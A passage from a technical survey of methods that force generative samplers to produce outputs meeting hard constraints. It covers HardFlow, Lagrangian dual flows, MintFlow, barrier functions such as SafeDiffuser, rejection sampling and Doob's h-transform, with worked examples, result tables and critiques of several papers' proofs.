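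For example, suppose values above 1 are forbidden and, at t = 0.5, a sample has x = 0.6 and v = 1.2. Its predicted start is 0 and its predicted end is 1.2. HardFlow moves the predicted end to 1 and x to 0.5. Projection at every step would have left x at 0.6, which is allowed. Conversely, HardFlow leaves a forbidden intermediate point unchanged if its predicted end is allowed and there is no objective to minimize.

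At t = 1, the predicted end is the sample itself, so the finished sample is allowed if the solver succeeds. In principle this holds for non-convex regions too, but there the solver may stop without finding an allowed solution. If there is no cost term, the last step is ordinary projection, so samples can still collect on the boundary, although the earlier corrections usually make the last one smaller. A separate theorem bounds how much worse the step-by-step solution is than the optimum for the whole path. The bound grows with errors in the predicted end and with the effect of ignoring later corrections.

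Li and colleagues tested HardFlow on a simulated robot arm that had to move around pillars and on a ball in a maze. Both tasks included obstacles absent from the training data. The constraints also required each movement to follow a fitted model of how the robot responds. The table gives the share of the 50 runs per task that were safe and the average time to generate a trajectory.

| Method | Arm: safe runs | Seconds | Maze: safe runs | Seconds |
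|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained flow matching | 6% | 0.06 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Projection after every step | 46% | 0.35 | 22% | 10.4 |
| Projection in later steps only | 76% | 0.24 | 30% | 6.2 |
| HardFlow | 100% | 0.19 | 100% | 4.1 |

The projection methods here were adapted from diffusion to flow matching, so the results do not measure the original 2024 sampler. Projecting only in the later steps was safer and faster than projecting throughout, which supports the view that early projection does harm. The safety rates come from running the trajectories in a simulator, so an unsafe run can mean either that a projection failed or that the robot departed from an allowed plan. All 50 of HardFlow's runs were safe, which means its failure rate is at most about 5.8% with 95% confidence. HardFlow also took about 50 times as long as the unconstrained model in the maze, which would be too slow for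 a robot that has to replan several times a second.

### Replacing the solver with multipliers

Most of the extra time in these methods goes into solving an optimisation problem at every step. Kurtz and Davydov (2026), in *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows*, replace it with extra variables that change along with the sample. For constraints of the form g(x) = 0, the sampler follows

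dx/dt = v − Jᵀ(μ + c · g) and dμ/dt = g / (1 − t)²,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of g, c is a fixed penalty strength, and μ contains one multiplier for each constraint, starting at zero.

A fixed penalty alone leaves a violation wherever the learned velocity keeps pushing the sample outwards. In one dimension, with g(x) = x, c = 10 and an outward velocity of 1, the penalty and the velocity balance at x = 0.1. The multiplier accumulates this violation over time, so its inward push grows until the violation disappears. Dividing by (1 − t)² makes the multiplier react faster as t approaches 1.

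The violation shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (1 − t)^α, for some α above zero, if the velocity and the path stay bounded, the constraints do not become redundant along the path, and the matrix JJᵀ stays close to a constant matrix. The last condition holds automatically for linear constraints. The theorem describes the limit as t approaches 1, but a program stops one step before that, so Kurtz and Davydov offer two final correction steps that move the sample closer to the constraint with little computation and no calls to the network.

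The theorem can be extended to inequalities by adding a slack variable for each one, which measures how much room is left before the limit. The experiments with inequalities used simpler equations that do not yet have a full convergence proof. On robot paths around six circular obstacles, the average violation was 0.0002 without the final corrections and 0.000016 with them. Generation took about 49 milliseconds with the corrections, compared with 3.9 seconds for a method that solved an optimisation problem at every step.

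These averages come from only 20 samples per task. They are not exactly zero, so the method, like landing, is approximate in practice. Kurtz and Davydov claim that the samples meet the constraints, but they do not claim that the samples follow the truncated distribution.

### MintFlow: the smallest push

Park, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *MintFlow*, try to disturb the model as little as possible. Their method first generates a complete sample and measures its violation H of an equality constraint. It then works backwards through the flow to find how a small change at an earlier time would affect H. If A is this sensitivity, the smallest change that cancels a single violation to first order is

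δ = −Aᵀ · H / ‖A‖².

For example, suppose a sample ends at 1.4 when it should end at 1, and the rest of the flow doubles any change made at time s. Then A is 2, H is 0.4 and δ is −0.2. The sampler adds δ at time s and continues with the original velocity field. To choose s, it compares several candidate times and minimises ‖δ‖² plus a term that favours later changes, which the flow has less time to amplify.

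The correction is exact if the constraint and the remaining flow are linear. Park and colleagues prove that otherwise the remaining violation is at most a constant times ‖δ‖². The sampler can repeat the correction to reduce it further.

They tested the method on generated solutions of the heat equation, with constraints on conservation and on the initial state. The table compares it with the unmodified model and with PCFM, a flow-matching sampler that uses projection. The Wasserstein distance is between the generated solutions and those from a numerical solver.

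| Method | Average violation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.049 |
| PCFM | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.449 |
| MintFlow | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.015 |

PCFM's violation was 27 times smaller than MintFlow's, but its distribution was about 31 times as far from the reference. For a physical simulation, MintFlow's small violation may be worth accepting for the better fit. But MintFlow does not meet a hard constraint, and the published version covers only equalities. Treating a violated inequality as an equality would aim samples at the boundary, where they would pile up as they do with projection.

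### Training with the projection in place

HardFlow, Lagrangian dual flows and MintFlow all leave the trained model unchanged. Christopher, Warner and Fioretto (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching*, argue that this causes much of the loss in quality, because the network learns to make good predictions before projection, while the user sees the result after it. They therefore put the projection into the training loss:

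loss = ‖P(x₀ + v) − x₁‖²,

where x₀ is the noise point, x₁ is the data point, and x₀ + v is the end that the network predicts from a point between them.

Suppose the first coordinate may not exceed 1 and the data point is (1, 0.5). The predictions (1.3, 0.5) and (1, 0.8) are both 0.3 away from it, so the ordinary loss is 0.09 for both. Projection moves the first prediction exactly onto the data point and leaves the second unchanged. The new loss is zero for the first and 0.09 for the second, so training concentrates on the error that projection cannot correct.

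Training requires gradients through the projection, so the program runs a fixed number of solver steps and differentiates through them. This makes the projection approximate during training, and the guarantee still depends on a successful projection at generation time. Christopher and colleagues tested the method on solutions of differential equations, local weather and the microstructure of materials, and reported better performance than earlier methods in all three settings.

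The new loss also does not discourage the network from predicting points far outside the region. For example, moving the first prediction from (1.3, 0.5) to (1.6, 0.5) does not change its projection, so the loss stays the same. Adding some of the ordinary loss would discourage such predictions.

The benefit of training through a correction seems to vary widely across other methods. In the robot experiment with joint limits, blocking the correction's gradient made the robot fail almost every time it tried to place a shoe, whereas training with Casper in place barely improved the routes. Joint training probably matters more when a method makes a large correction at every step than when it makes a single correction at the end.

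### Projection as an output layer

For a model that produces its output in one pass, the projection can be the last layer of the network. Stoian and Giunchiglia's disjunctive refinement layer does this for tabular data whose rules combine linear inequalities with "and" and "or". It handles the columns in a fixed order. If a value breaks a rule given the values in earlier columns, the layer moves it to the nearest bound that still leaves an allowed value for every later column. To find these bounds, a program eliminates the later columns' variables from the rules in advance, which can produce a very large number of derived rules.

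The result always satisfies the rules, up to rounding, but it depends on the order and need not be the nearest allowed point. The square with a triangle removed shows this. The point (0.1, −0.2) lies inside the triangle, and different methods move it to different places:

| Method | Result | Straight-line distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement layer, horizontal coordinate first | (0.1, −0.5) | 0.30 |
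| Refinement layer, vertical coordinate first | (0.35, −0.2) | 0.25 |
| Ordinary projection | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.22 |

All three results are on the edge of the triangle. In a table of data, projection makes values cluster at the limits set by the rules. If a generator proposes prices of 310,000, 350,000 and 390,000 dollars for three houses in a postcode where the price must exceed 400,000, the layer changes all three to the same price, just above 400,000. Real prices are unlikely to have such a spike, so anyone who analyses the synthetic table could mistake it for a feature of the market. The generator also gets no direct signal to raise a price that the layer has replaced, because small changes to the proposed price have no effect on the output.

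*DisjunctiveNet* projects all the variables together, minimising the sum of the absolute changes. In the triangle example, this gives (0.35, −0.2), with a total change of 0.25. The layer replaces the allowed region with the region's convex hull, which also contains forbidden points. However, its linear program has a separate copy of the variables for each convex piece of the region, and a weight for how much that piece contributes to the answer. At every corner of this enlarged problem, one piece has all the weight, so the answer lies in an allowed piece.

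The guarantee therefore holds only if the solver returns a corner. For the point (0, −0.1), the nearest allowed points by this measure are (−0.3, −0.1) and (0.3, −0.1), each with a change of 0.3. Their average is also an optimal solution of the linear program, but it is the original point, which lies inside the triangle. A solver that stops between two equally good corners could return it.

The exact version also needs every combination of alternatives from the active rules. Ten rules with three alternatives each give 59,049 combinations. A smaller version takes the hull of each rule separately and needs only 30 pieces in this example, but the intersection of these hulls can include forbidden corners, so it is only approximate in general.

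### Projecting a predicted distribution

ProbHardE2E, presented at ICLR in 2026, projects a predicted distribution rather than one output at a time, and trains the network on the result. The projected distribution can be computed exactly when the prediction is Gaussian and the constraint is a linear equation, because the projection is then an affine map, which turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian.

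The result of projection also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 10 and 20 for two shops, with independent errors of standard deviation 1 and 3, and the total must be 33. Ordinary projection adds 1.5 to each forecast. Conditioning the Gaussian on the total divides the missing 3 in proportion to the variances, which are 1 and 9, and gives 10.3 and 22.7. Projection produces exactly the same distribution as conditioning if its distance divides each squared change by that forecast's variance. At least for linear equations, this weighting answers the objection of Li, Sahu and colleagues that projection ignores how probable the new point is.

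For inequalities, projection puts probability on the boundary, so ordinary likelihood training fails. A proper scoring rule solves this. Such a rule gives its best average score to the true distribution, and some of these rules do not need a density. One example is the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where F(x) is the predicted probability of a value up to x, and y is the observed value. Lower is better.

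If every observation is at or above zero, projecting a one-dimensional prediction onto that range lowers its CRPS by the integral of F² over the negative numbers, so projection never makes the score worse. Truncation can make it worse. In the half-normal example, the average score is 0.336 for the ordinary Gaussian, 0.335 after projection and 0.345 after truncation, while the true distribution scores 0.330. Truncation after training gives a better log-likelihood than projection but a worse CRPS.

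If a program projects each sample from the prediction exactly, every projected sample is allowed. Summarising these samples with a new Gaussian would again give forbidden values positive probability. In the half-normal example, a Gaussian with the projected distribution's mean of 0.824 and standard deviation of 0.555 puts 6.9% of its probability below zero. Replacing a curved constraint with a flat approximation makes the calculation easy, but samples from the resulting Gaussian generally do not lie on the true curve.

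## Steering the sampler with barrier functions

Projection acts only after a point has left the allowed region. Barrier functions, which control engineers use for robots and vehicles, limit how fast a moving system may approach the region's edge. Since 2023, several groups have applied them to samplers, treating the partly generated sample as the moving system.

### A limit on the rate of approach

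A control barrier function is a smooth function h(x) that is zero or positive in the allowed region and negative outside it. For a round pillar of radius 1 centred at the origin, h(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 works. A system that starts in the allowed region stays there if its motion always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α · h,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. At the edge, h is zero, so it cannot fall any further. Elsewhere it may fall, but no faster than an exponential decay at rate α, which never reaches zero.

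A sampler moves x with some velocity v. In flow matching the network outputs v, and in a diffusion model v is the change over one denoising step divided by the step's length. The rate of change of h is then ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of h. If this rate is too low, a program adds the smallest correction u that restores the condition:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (v + u) ≥ −α · h(x).

This is a small quadratic program. With a single obstacle, its solution is a formula:

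u = max(0, −α · h − ∇h · v) · ∇h / ‖∇h‖².

Suppose a sample at (1.5, 0) moves towards the pillar with v = (−2, 1), and α is 1.2. Then h is 1.25 and ∇h is (3, 0), so h changes at a rate of −6, but the condition requires a rate of at least −1.5. Adding the correction u = (1.5, 0) raises the rate to −1.5 and changes the velocity to (−0.5, 1). After a step of length 0.5, the sample is at (1.25, 0.5), where h is 0.81. Without the correction, it would have been at (0.5, 0.5), inside the pillar.

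The condition describes continuous motion, but over a finite step the slope of h only approximates its change. For the pillar, h curves upwards, so its true value after a step is never below the slope's prediction, and an allowed sample stays allowed as long as α times the step length is at most 1. If the sample has to stay inside a disc instead, h(x) = 1 − ‖x‖² curves downwards, so the true value is below the prediction. A sample that moves along the rim gets no correction, so its straight steps carry it outside, as in ordinary flow matching.

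### SafeDiffuser and its traps

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this correction to every point of a planned path at every denoising step. The path starts as Gaussian noise, so some of its points usually begin inside obstacles. For those points, the condition makes h increase, but the violation only decays exponentially and never quite reaches zero. The 2023 proof relied on the sampler's noise to carry each point across the obstacle's edge, and concluded that this happens with "almost probability 1". In the maze tests, h still ended a few ten-millionths below zero, which the paper attributed to computation errors or to the finite steps.

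Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced this argument in the peer-reviewed version. Their robust-safe variant uses the target h ≥ γ, where γ is a small margin that covers the remaining violation. For example, a point near the pillar's centre starts with h close to −1, so a margin of 0.007 is enough if generation lasts long enough to reduce a violation by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The proof still treats denoising as continuous motion.

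In the robust-safe variant, a point of the path that is outside an obstacle can never pass through it, even early in generation when the path is still mostly noise. If the point is on the wrong side, it gets stuck at the obstacle's edge while its neighbours move on. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, and count one whenever a point lies on an edge and is more than a set distance from the previous point. The line between the two points can then run through the obstacle, although both points are allowed.

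Two other variants loosen the constraint early on:

- The relaxed-safe variant adds a variable r to the condition, which lets h rise more slowly or fall. The program minimises ‖r‖² along with the change in velocity. The weight on r in the condition falls to zero before generation ends, and from then on the condition is strict.
- The time-varying-safe variant requires h ≥ σ, where σ starts at or below the sample's initial value of h and rises to zero by the end.

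The table shows the results in a maze with obstacles that the training paths did not avoid. The score measures how well a simulated robot did when it followed the plan.

| Method | Lowest h | Paths with a trapped point | With two or more | Score | Seconds per denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified diffusion | −0.983 | not reported | not reported | 1.598 | 0.006 |
| Robust-safe | 0.010 | 100% | 100% | 1.519 | 0.106 |
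| Relaxed-safe | 0.010 | 46% | 17% | 1.557 | 0.107 |
| Time-varying-safe | 0.003 | 47% | 21% | 1.543 | 0.107 |
| Relaxed-safe, last ten steps only | 0.010 | 39% | 8% | 1.527 | 0.011 |

The scores varied by about 0.2 to 0.3 between runs, so the differences between the scores mean little. Xiao and colleagues list both relaxed variants as free of local traps, but nearly half of the paths from these variants contained one. Applying the correction only in the last ten steps did slightly better and took a tenth of the time, which is consistent with early enforcement causing the traps. The relaxed variants probably also need enough steps after the constraint has tightened, since both mostly failed in the ten-step comparison with PolyFlow.

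Most of the extra time goes into a general-purpose solver, which raises the total for 256 denoising steps from about 1.5 to 27 seconds. Merging the constraints into one, or considering only the two most violated, allows a formula to replace the solver and cuts the time to 0.007 seconds per step.

In a test with a robot arm, using the correction to keep the joints within their limits raised the average reward from 0.650 to 0.925, possibly because it prevented collisions in the simulator.

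A path can consist entirely of allowed points and still be impossible for a robot to follow. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, use discrete barrier conditions as constraints on short plans. The robot carries out only the first action of each plan, then plans again. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *D-SafeMPC*, combine barrier functions with a second optimiser that refines the trajectory at each denoising step. They tested this on a Franka robot arm, mostly in simulation, and report better safety and success rates than earlier methods.

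### Constricting barriers

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, also start with a loose constraint. If t runs from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished sample, they require

h(x) + ε(t) ≥ 0.

The allowance ε starts large enough to include the initial noise, never grows, and ends at zero. A sample that starts at the pillar's centre needs an initial allowance of 1. If the allowance shrinks at a constant rate, the sample must be at least 0.71 from the centre halfway through and at least 1 at the end.

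This is the time-varying variant of SafeDiffuser with σ = −ε. The new part is a proof for finite steps with noise. At each step, the program first draws the noise and then chooses a correction such that

h(x_new) + ε(t_new) ≥ (1 − α · Δt) · (h(x) + ε(t)),

where Δt is the step length. The theorem states that if this holds at every step and α · Δt is at most 1, the finished sample is allowed, whatever noise the program drew. The proof is short. If the current sample satisfies the loose constraint, the right-hand side is not negative, so the next sample satisfies it too, and at the end ε is zero. The region need not be convex, and the network need not be accurate.

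The theorem assumes that the program meets this condition exactly, but the published algorithm replaces h(x_new) with the straight-line prediction from the slope of h. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have not bounded the violation that can build up from this error. In their image and robot experiments, h is a tolerance minus a sum of squares. It curves downwards like the disc's h, so the prediction always overestimates h(x_new).

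They report no violations in any finished sample. The experiments were as follows:

- Lorenz system: A diffusion model generated 1,000-step solutions of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. Without corrections, the curves looked right but did not follow the equations. With them, the average squared mismatch stayed within 0.001. Most of the correction took place in the first 40% of generation.
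- Bedroom images: The constraint fixed a patch of 50 by 70 pixels to show a given window. It separates into one small problem per pixel, and solving them took about 33 milliseconds per step, or 13% of the normal running time.
- Robot pushing a block: The constraint limited how sharply the planned motion could bend. Violations fell from 14 per episode to none over 100 episodes, and the average reward stayed at 0.92. The time per plan rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

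A hundred episodes without a violation put an upper bound of about 3% on the violation rate per episode. None of the experiments involved avoiding obstacles, where traps would be most likely. The allowance in the experiments depends on the initial violation, so a point that starts outside an obstacle has almost no allowance and can get stuck, as in the robust-safe variant. The definition permits a larger allowance, which would probably help.

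In another image test, the patch had to match either of two windows, which makes the allowed region non-convex. The barrier for such a choice is the larger of two functions, h₁ and h₂. Gadginmath and colleagues smoothed it to

(1/β) · ln(exp(β · h₁) + exp(β · h₂)),

where β sets the sharpness. Different random seeds produced different windows, as intended. But the smoothed value exceeds the true maximum by up to 0.693/β, so it can be positive when both constraints fail. Subtracting 0.693/β would restore the guarantee.

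The method failed on Stable Diffusion, which generates a compressed code that a decoder turns into an image. The window came out blurred and in the wrong colours. Gadginmath and colleagues blame the decoder because it cannot be inverted, but this does not fully explain the failure. They computed h on the decoded image, so a code with h ≥ 0 gives an allowed image even if the decoder cannot be inverted. The sampler must have failed to reach such a code, perhaps because the decoder cannot reproduce the window closely enough or because h is too curved for the straight-line prediction.

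### How far the corrections shift the distribution

Gadginmath and colleagues also state a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the corrected distribution from the original:

divergence ≤ ½ · E[Σ ‖u‖² · Δt / g²],

where g is the noise strength and the sum runs over the steps. The division by g² suggests that corrections do least harm early in generation, when the noise is strong.

The bound doesn't hold for their sampler. Suppose the allowed values are x ≥ 0 and h(x) = x. In the experiments, the initial allowance is the violation plus a small margin, so h plus the allowance ε starts at the same value for every sample that starts below zero. For those that need a correction at every step, this value shrinks by the same factor each time, so they all finish at the same point. The corrected sampler gives that point positive probability and the original gives it none, so the divergence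 is infinite, while the right-hand side of the bound is finite.

The proof of the divergence bound assumes that the program chooses u before drawing the noise, but the program chooses u afterward, as the safety theorem requires. If the program chose u first, the formula would be correct, but a large enough draw could carry the sample out of the allowed region.

The image experiment gives some direct evidence about the shift. Outside the fixed patch, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell from 7.35 to about 6.6, which Gadginmath and colleagues attribute to the window that all the corrected images share. The FID between corrected and ordinary images was about 47 for all four schedules they tried for ε. This is hard to interpret because even two small samples from the same model have an FID well above zero, and the paper gives no such baseline.

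The schedule did affect the straight-line prediction. The largest error in a single step was 5.8 for a schedule that tightened quickly at first and 22.7 for one that Gadginmath and colleagues describe as tightening mostly late. The tolerance for each pixel was only 0.005, so there were no violations at the end only because later steps made up for such errors.

### Emerging barriers

*EB-MBD* (Mishra and Manchester, 2025) also tightens a constraint gradually, but for a planner without a trained network. Model-based diffusion draws random action sequences around the current plan, simulates them, and moves the plan towards their average, giving more weight to sequences that score better on the objective. Sequences that hit an obstacle get zero weight. In a crowded space nearly every sequence hits one, so the planner has almost nothing to average.

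The emerging barrier adds this term to the cost:

−μ · ln(g(x) + c),

where g is the distance to the closest obstacle, negative in a collision, and μ sets the strength. The offset c starts so large that every sequence counts and falls to zero by the end. Unlike the log barrier in confined diffusion, this one does not need a convex region. It also needs no gradients and no quadratic program.

On a two-dimensional course, the average final distance from the target fell from 4.36 to 0.23, and the running time stayed close to 0.038 seconds. Projecting after every step took 50 seconds and ended 4.85 from the target. A simulated underwater robot that had to reach into a box succeeded 48% of the time, up from 22%.

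The method does not guarantee that the final plan avoids the forbidden region. If the boundary advances faster than the plan can move, every random sequence violates it and the planner gets no information. Mishra and Manchester derive a lower bound on the share of usable sequences. In a simplified version of the bound, if the plan is 0.1 from the boundary and the random sequences have a standard deviation of 0.05, an advance of 0.05 leaves about 84% of them usable, and an advance of 0.2 leaves about 2%. Using more steps or a larger μ reduces the risk, but a larger μ also keeps the plan further from obstacles and can worsen its objective value.

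### Safe particle flow

Yi and colleagues apply barrier functions to Bayesian inference, where the aim is to approximate a posterior distribution without leaving the safe set. They represent the distribution by particles that start from the prior and move towards the posterior, and the usual quadratic program corrects each particle's velocity. To extend the argument from particles to the density q, they define

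H(q) = −∫ h(x) · q(x) dx over the forbidden region.

H is the average depth of violation, and it is zero only if q gives the forbidden region no probability. Their theorem states that H shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt) and stays at zero once it gets there. The theorem assumes a bounded space, a non-empty safe set, and particles that move without random noise and never leave the space.

The theorem does not guarantee a violation probability of zero after a finite time. A particle that starts outside the allowed region and gets only the minimum push has h(t) = h(0) · e^(−αt), which stays negative. The average depth of violation can therefore shrink a thousandfold while the share of particles outside stays the same. A margin like SafeDiffuser's would solve this for inequality constraints.

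In a test with 1,000 particles, where the safe set was an arc of a circle, Yi and colleagues report that the particles met both constraints. The method took 9.9 seconds. A projection method took 9.6 seconds but violated the inequality, and a method with slack variables took 176 seconds and left some particles slightly outside the arc.

### When the quadratic program has no solution

With one obstacle, a correction always exists unless ∇h is zero, as it is at the centre of the pillar. Near the centre, the correction can be much larger than needed. At a distance of 0.01 from the centre, raising h by 0.05 requires a move of about 0.21, but the straight-line prediction gives 2.5, which moves the sample far past the pillar's edge.

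Two obstacles can make the conditions contradict each other. Suppose two pillars of radius 1 overlap, with centres at (−0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0), and a noisy sample starts at the origin. The left pillar's condition requires a move to the right and the right pillar's requires a move to the left, so the program has no solution, although moving straight up by 0.6 would take the sample out of the pillars. Yi and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the conditions are always compatible, which is hard to check on a real map.

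Adding slack variables ensures that the solver always returns an answer, but the answer may break the constraint. SafeDiffuser's relaxed-safe variant eventually makes the condition strict, and the solver can then fail to return an answer. Keeping some slack to the end penalizes violations but does not guarantee that the final sample satisfies the constraint.

Another way to handle many obstacles is to merge their functions into one. All of them have to be non-negative, so the merged barrier is a smooth version of the smallest:

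h(x) = −(1/β) · ln Σ exp(−β · hᵢ(x)).

The merged value never exceeds the true minimum, so it never marks a forbidden point as allowed, but it can close narrow passages. In the middle of a doorway 0.6 metres wide, each side is 0.3 metres away. With β = 2 per metre, the merged value there is 0.3 − 0.693/2, or about −0.05, and the whole doorway becomes forbidden. Raising β to 20 per metre reduces the gap between the merged value and the true minimum to 3.5 centimetres, but the gradient then turns more sharply between the two sides, so the sampler needs shorter steps. Merging also doesn't solve the problem of the overlapping pillars, because the two gradients cancel at the origin.

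## Conditioning a trained model exactly: rejection sampling and Doob's h-transform

Projection and barrier functions both change how likely the allowed outputs are relative to each other. Rejection sampling does not. It draws from the trained model, checks the constraint, and draws again until a sample passes. For any part A of the allowed region, the first draw lands in A with probability q(A). A second draw happens only if the first was forbidden, so it adds e · q(A), a third adds e² · q(A), and so on. The total is

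q(A) · (1 + e + e² + …) = q(A) / (1 − e),

which is exactly the truncated distribution, including its better log-likelihood.

This argument works for any model and any shape of region, and it needs only a yes-or-no test. The test can also check a whole path, including the lines between predicted positions, which the guarantees of PAL and PolyFlow don't cover.

### How many draws it takes

Rejection sampling needs an average of 1/(1 − e) draws per accepted sample, where e is the probability the model gives to the forbidden region. If e is 20%, that is 1.25 draws. If a trajectory has 30 time steps and each independently has an 80% chance of being allowed, the whole trajectory is allowed with probability 0.8³⁰, or about 0.12%, so each accepted trajectory takes about 800 draws on average.

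The number of draws needed depends heavily on whether failures at different steps are independent. If the same 20% of trajectories failed at every step, an average of 1.25 draws would still be enough. Real trajectories usually fall between independence and complete overlap, because a path that enters a building at one moment is often still inside it at the next.

If the model generates the steps in order, a program can abandon a trajectory at its first violation. In the independent case, an attempt then lasts five steps on average instead of 30. The result is still exact if the program restarts from the beginning. Redrawing only the failed step would take about 38 step draws in total, but this is exact only if the steps are independent. Otherwise it distorts the distribution in the same way as stepwise masking.

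### When the draws run out

The number of draws has no upper limit, so a system with a deadline needs a fallback. If it has time for N draws, all of them fail with probability e^N. With a leak of e = 20%, a planner that makes ten decisions a second and has time for five draws per decision would run out of draws about once every five minutes. With ten draws per decision, this would happen about once in eleven days of continuous operation.

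These figures assume that the leak is the same for every input. Kurscheidt and colleagues found leaks of up to 70% on certain campus trajectories, and at a 70% leak, ten draws all fail 2.8% of the time. The fallback is therefore used most often in the scenes that the model handles worst.

With a fallback, the output follows the mixture

(1 − e^N) · q_C + e^N · r,

where r is the distribution of the fallback's outputs. The constraint still holds if all of these are allowed. Returning the last rejected draw would leave a violation probability of e^N. Projecting that draw would keep every output allowed but put probability e^N on the boundary. In the half-normal example, this gives 9.3% at exactly zero with one draw, 0.9% with two and 0.08% with three. One draw is ordinary projection, and more draws bring the result closer to truncation.

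A robot could instead stop or continue with its last accepted plan. Either choice needs its own check, because a plan that was safe a second ago may now lead into a parked van, and stopping is unsafe on a level crossing.

### Deriving the h-transform

Rejection sampling wastes whole samples because it applies the constraint only at the end. Doob's h-transform, named after the mathematician Joseph Doob, changes each step of the sampler so that every finished sample is allowed and the distribution is still exactly the truncated one. It uses the function

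h(x, t) = the probability that the original sampler, now at x at time t, will finish in the allowed region.

Menzo (2026), in *Conservation laws and effective hadronization models*, gives a short derivation for a problem in particle physics, where a string of energy breaks into particles one random step at a time but the finished set must conserve energy and momentum. If x is the current state and y the next one, Bayes' rule gives

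P(y | x, allowed end) = P(allowed end | y, x) · P(y | x) / P(allowed end | x).

The sampler's future depends only on its current state, so the first factor on the right is h(y) and the denominator is h(x). The new probability of each step is therefore the old one multiplied by h(y)/h(x).

In the earlier stepwise masking example, h is 0.01 after A, 1 after B and 0.109 at the start. The model's probability of 0.9 for A therefore becomes 0.9 · 0.01/0.109, or 0.083, which matches exact conditioning.

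In a diffusion sampler, a short step of length Δt draws y from a Gaussian with mean x + b · Δt and variance g² · Δt, where b is the drift. Over such a short distance,

h(y)/h(x) ≈ exp(∇ln h(x) · (y − x)).

Multiplying a Gaussian by this exponential and rescaling it leaves the variance unchanged and moves the mean by g² · Δt · ∇ln h. The corrected drift is therefore

b + g² · ∇ln h(x, t).

The starting distribution also has to change, because noise points that are likely to lead to an allowed sample should be more common. The starting density becomes p(x₀) · h(x₀, 0) / P(allowed end). Multiplying this by the factors h(y)/h(x) from every step cancels all the intermediate values of h. The result is the path's original probability divided by P(allowed end) if the path ends in the allowed region, and 0 otherwise, which is the truncated distribution again. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under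 Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) proves this for continuous time, including the final moment, when h jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary of the allowed region.

For example, suppose the allowed values are x ≥ 0, g is 1, and the rest of the process only adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correction is 0.009 at x = 1.5, where a sample is almost certain to finish in the allowed region, 0.58 at x = 0.5, and 3.05 at x = −0.5. If a sample is still at −0.1 when the remaining noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, the correction is about 1,000.

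A barrier function applies no correction to a sample that meets its condition, whereas the h-transform corrects every sample that could still end in the forbidden region. The size of the correction preserves the trained model's relative probabilities among allowed outputs. Because the h-transform constrains only the final output, a sample can pass through an obstacle early in generation, which avoids the local traps that occur in SafeDiffuser.

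### Estimating h from the model's own runs

For a real model, h has no formula, so Guo and colleagues train a network to estimate it. They run the trained sampler many times, record the states along each run, and label each run 1 if it ended in the allowed region and 0 if not. The network learns to predict the label from the state and time by minimising the squared error. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the probability that the label is 1, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result is h.

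The sampler needs ∇ln h, however, and a small error in h can be a large error in its slope. A second version of the method therefore trains another network to predict ∇h. If the state moves from x to y in a short time δ, the average of

(h(y) − h(x)) · (y − x) / (g² · δ)

is close to ∇h(x), and this quantity is the second network's training target.

Guo and colleagues bound the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Their two lemmas together give

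distance from the truncated data distribution ≤ 3D/(2ρ) + η · g_max · √T / 2.

D is the distance between the trained model and the data, ρ is a lower bound on the probability that the data are allowed, η is the largest error in ∇ln h, g_max is the largest noise strength, and T is the length of generation. (The combined theorem, as printed, omits g_max.) The first term would also apply to rejection sampling, because it comes from errors in the trained model. If D is 1%, this term is 3% when half the data are allowed and 150% when 1% are allowed. A bound of 150% is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 100%.

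The second term assumes that the network stays within a fixed error η of the true correction everywhere. This is hard to meet because the true correction outside the allowed region grows without limit near the end of generation, so a network with bounded outputs cannot match it there. The term also omits the error from the starting distribution, although both versions of the method start from ordinary noise.

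A second theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance without using ρ explicitly, and Guo and colleagues conclude that this distance stays stable for rare events. But the constant in the bound still depends on ρ. One of the theorem's ten assumptions is that the average of h^(−3/2) over the conditioned paths is at most K, and this average is always at least ρ^(−3/2). When 1% of the data are allowed, K must therefore be at least 1,000. The theorem also requires the data to have a single peak, which rules out a forecast with two likely routes.

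In the simplest test, the target was a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, restricted to values above 3. The largest gap between the generated and correct cumulative distributions was 0.069 for the first version and 0.044 for the second. Guo and colleagues call these gaps small, but their significance tests overwhelmingly reject an exact match. On a two-dimensional Gaussian restricted to one corner, the second version was also closer, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.077 compared with 0.345 for the first.

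In a more realistic test, Guo and colleagues generated 64-day price histories for four US stocks, conditioned on Tesla's total log return over the last ten days being below −5%. The table shows the average return of a portfolio with equal amounts of each stock over the final five days. In theory, the learned correction should have a strength of 1, but they multiplied it by 5 or 2 to get closer to the accepted samples.

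| Method | Strength 1 | Chosen strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, accepted samples only | −2.21% | not applicable |
| Slope taken from the learned h | −0.01% | −1.34% (strength 5) |
| Slope learned separately | −0.36% | −1.13% (strength 2) |

At the theoretical strength, neither version came close, so the learned corrections were far too weak.

Guo and colleagues report no satisfaction rates for these tests. In another example, where waiting times had to exceed 1, about 9% of the samples were below 1. They present this softness as more realistic. But in their simulation of a hospital in flu season, the soft version produced shorter queues than exactly truncated times did, so a hospital that used it to plan for this scenario would provide too few beds.

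### Estimating h without training

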